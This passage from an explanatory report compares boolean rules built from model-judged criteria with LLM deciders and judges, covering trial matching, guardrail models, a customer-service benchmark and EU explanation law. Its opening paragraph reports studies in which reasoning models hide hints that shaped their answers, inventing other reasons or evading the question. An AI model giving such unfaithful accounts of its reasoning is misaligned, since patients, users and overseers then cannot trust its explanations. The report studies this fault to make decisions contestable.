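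Larger models have a similar problem. Tapwal and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, which found that advanced reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests this more directly. It inserts a hint into a model's reasoning that leads the model to leave an expected item off a list, then asks why the item is missing. A second model classifies the reply as disclosing the hint, inventing another reason or evading the question. As the title indicates, models tend not to disclose the hint.

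*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) tests explanations in trial matching. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers had another model edit the patient's record to remove the stated reasons, then ran the first model again. Depending on the system, between 27% and 65% of the rejections turned into acceptances. Asking one system to list everything that would have to change raised its rate only from 49% to 58%.

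Some of these failures may come from bad edits, since a clinician who checked a sample of the edits found only about 80% valid. In others, the explanation may have given one real reason and left out another, as with the family's home. Either way, a patient couldn't rely on the explanation. The bias assessments that Huang and colleagues studied had a related fault, because the models' labels often didn't follow from their own answers.

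Researchers can also try to work out a decider's policy from its verdicts. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarises a judge's behaviour in detecting harmful content as a short set of rules and checks them against individual cases. People who saw these rules found them more useful than a simpler summary, but understood the judge only marginally better. Such rules describe only the judge's past verdicts, and its next verdict may not follow them.

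### Verdicts that come with their assumptions

The trial-matching researchers call their own system VERDICT, but it is unrelated to Kalra and Tang's software library. A language model translates the texts into logic, and a solver decides. Other steps make the system's decisions easier to examine. Before the solver runs, the system marks each fact about the patient as observed, filled in under a written policy on missing information, or unknown. Afterwards, a second solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision, and a language model puts the results into words.

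The second solver serves the same purpose for a long medical formula as trying sixteen combinations does for the shop. It finds what would make an eligible patient ineligible.

In one example, a system that used only a language model rejected a 10-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea because of his age, although the trial's listed criteria set no age limit. VERDICT accepted him and listed what staff still had to confirm, such as whether he took any medication. In blind comparisons, a clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to those of one model-only system in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties. In 16 comparisons with another model-only system, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations in 11 and the other system's in three, with two ties. These results are encouraging, but they reflect one clinician's opinion of 32 cases.

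The researchers also tested whether model-only systems follow the written policy on missing information. Even after a separate step had applied the policy to each criterion, the systems' final verdicts matched the policy only 71% to 81% of the time. The output of VERDICT's solver always matches the policy as long as the earlier steps have translated the criteria and the record correctly.

### Removing a clause

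Suppose the shop decides that a correct, private reply is good enough and drops the clause (C2 OR C4), leaving C1 AND C3. The verdict changes for only one of the sixteen combinations, where a draft meets C1 and C3 but fails both C2 and C4. The shop blocked these drafts under the old rule and would send them under the new one. If it has stored the answers for its last 10,000 drafts, it can find every affected draft with a simple search. If there are 150, an employee can read them all before the change takes effect.

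This works only if the shop has stored the answers it needs. A decision tree that checks C3 first and stops when a draft fails has no answers on the other criteria for that draft. The tree's records are enough for dropping (C2 OR C4), because any draft that reached those questions had already passed C3 and C1. To drop C3 instead, the shop would have to ask the remaining questions about every draft that C3 had blocked. Rewording a criterion also requires new model calls, but only for that criterion.

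With an LLM decider, the shop would delete a sentence from the prompt. This is easier for an employee who doesn't like formulas, but the shop would have to run all 10,000 drafts again to see the effect. If the decider changes 2% of its verdicts between two runs with the same prompt, about 200 verdicts would change regardless of the edit, more than the 150 that the shop meant to change. The shop would need several runs with each prompt to separate the effect of the edit from this random variation.

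Deleting a criterion from a language model's prompt may not stop the model from enforcing it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* with guardrail models that read a policy from their prompt. They took texts that broke the policy, removed only the rules that each text broke, and counted how often the verdict changed to "safe". It changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for a version that reasons first, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to enforce custom policies. In a separate test, reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. A boolean rule stops enforcing a criterion once someone removes it, and the order of the criteria in an AND doesn't affect the verdict.

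Li and colleagues' system has to cite a clause for every "unsafe" verdict, so an operator who disagrees knows which clause to check or rewrite. But Li and colleagues don't report how often the cited clause is the right one. The model does the rest of its reasoning in internal states that nobody can read, so the citation doesn't prove that the clause caused the verdict. On a test that included reordered policies and missing rules, the system's accuracy was 72.2%, almost the same as DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

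### Holding a judge to its own findings

*CXBench* (October 2026) tests customer-service agents on 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agents have to pass both coded checks and a language model judge. The coded checks cover things like the order of events, and the judge assesses what needs interpretation, such as whether the agent made promises it couldn't keep. The judge returns an overall verdict with a list of findings. Each finding shows whether the agent met one requirement and where the evidence is in the record.

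A short procedure then compares the judge's verdict with its findings:

- If any finding is a fail, the judge's verdict becomes a fail, however minor the fault.
- If there are findings and all of them are passes, it becomes a pass.
- If there are no findings, the original verdict stands.

The findings therefore work as sub-judgements, and a boolean rule has the last word.

The procedure changed only two of 840 verdicts, and the two agents affected had already failed for other reasons. This is only weak evidence that a good judge can apply a simple AND reliably, because the judge's output format lists the overall verdict before the findings, and the model may have chosen findings to fit the verdict.

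The agents reached the right outcome in 582 runs. The graders would have rejected this many of those runs for breaking the required process:

| Grader | Runs rejected |
|---|---|
| Coded checks alone | 137 |
| Judge alone | 428 |
| Both together | 466 |

The judge caught most of the violations, and the coded checks added 38 rejections. These counts don't show which grader is more accurate. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fails but only 23 of its 33 passes. The judge therefore seems more likely to miss a violation than to report a false one, which is a reason to add coded checks. However, the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, and they give no comparable accuracy figures for the coded checks or the combined grader.

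The researchers also used the stored findings to test a change of rules. When they allowed one agent to submit forms itself, its success rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. They then removed the checks related to direct submission and rescored the same records. The rate rose to 18.3%, so those checks had caused almost the whole drop. If they had stored only an overall verdict for each run, they would have had to grade every run again.

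### What EU law requires

Some organisations have a legal duty to explain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do in practice.

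On 27 February 2025, the court ruled that people in the customer's position are entitled to an explanation of how the decision was taken, as Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports. The company has to explain the procedure and principles but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which then assesses it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

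A lender with a boolean rule could base its explanation on the rule and show a court that the two match. A lender with an LLM decider could describe its prompt and the data it used, but it would struggle to show that its explanation matches how the model reached the decision. The rule alone wouldn't be a good explanation, though, because few customers would know what the criteria meant or how the lender had applied them.

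Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system a right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the organisation that used the system to make the decision must provide it. A lender that bought its system from another company would therefore have to explain the decision to the customer itself.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026 and that a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postpones only certain obligations. Article 86 appears to have applied since that date, because it is in the Act's chapter on enforcement, not the chapter that sets the requirements for high-risk systems. But Article 86 refers to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules for those systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's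 *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator. The right may therefore have little practical effect before then. The shop's checks on its refund letters are unlikely to count as high-risk in any case.

### What a transparent rule can hide

A boolean rule explains only the last step of a decision. Anyone can see that C3 blocked the draft containing the order number, but not why the model treated the number as personal data. The model's explanation for C3 may be no more faithful than a decider's explanation for the whole verdict. PL-Guard's traces likewise show the probability of each predicate but not why the model assigned it.

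A vaguely worded criterion can also leave as much to the model's discretion as a decider's prompt does. If the shop replaced its four criteria with "the reply is suitable", anyone could read the rule, but no one could learn from it what makes a reply suitable. "The tone is polite" has the same problem to a lesser degree.

A policy on missing information can have a similar effect. In another example from the trial-matching study, VERDICT classified a 65-year-old man as eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lung, although his record confirmed only that he was old enough. The system listed twelve other items for staff to check, which made the gaps visible. The verdict matched the reference label, but it depended mostly on how the system treated missing facts. The researchers also traced 59 cases in which VERDICT's results differed from a benchmark's official labels. They attributed 31 to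 the way it filled in missing information, ten to errors in translating the criteria, and none to the solver's logic.

Separate criteria still make a verdict easier to contest. An employee who disagrees with C3 can look at the order number and decide whether it is personal data, without trusting the model's explanation. Disputing a broad criterion such as "suitable" would reopen the whole decision. A team that wants its verdicts to be open to challenge should therefore write criteria that a person can check against the text, and store the passage behind each answer. The trial-matching researchers warn that a solver's trace can look authoritative even when its facts are subtly wrong, so someone who wants to appeal needs to see the stored passages as well as the rule.
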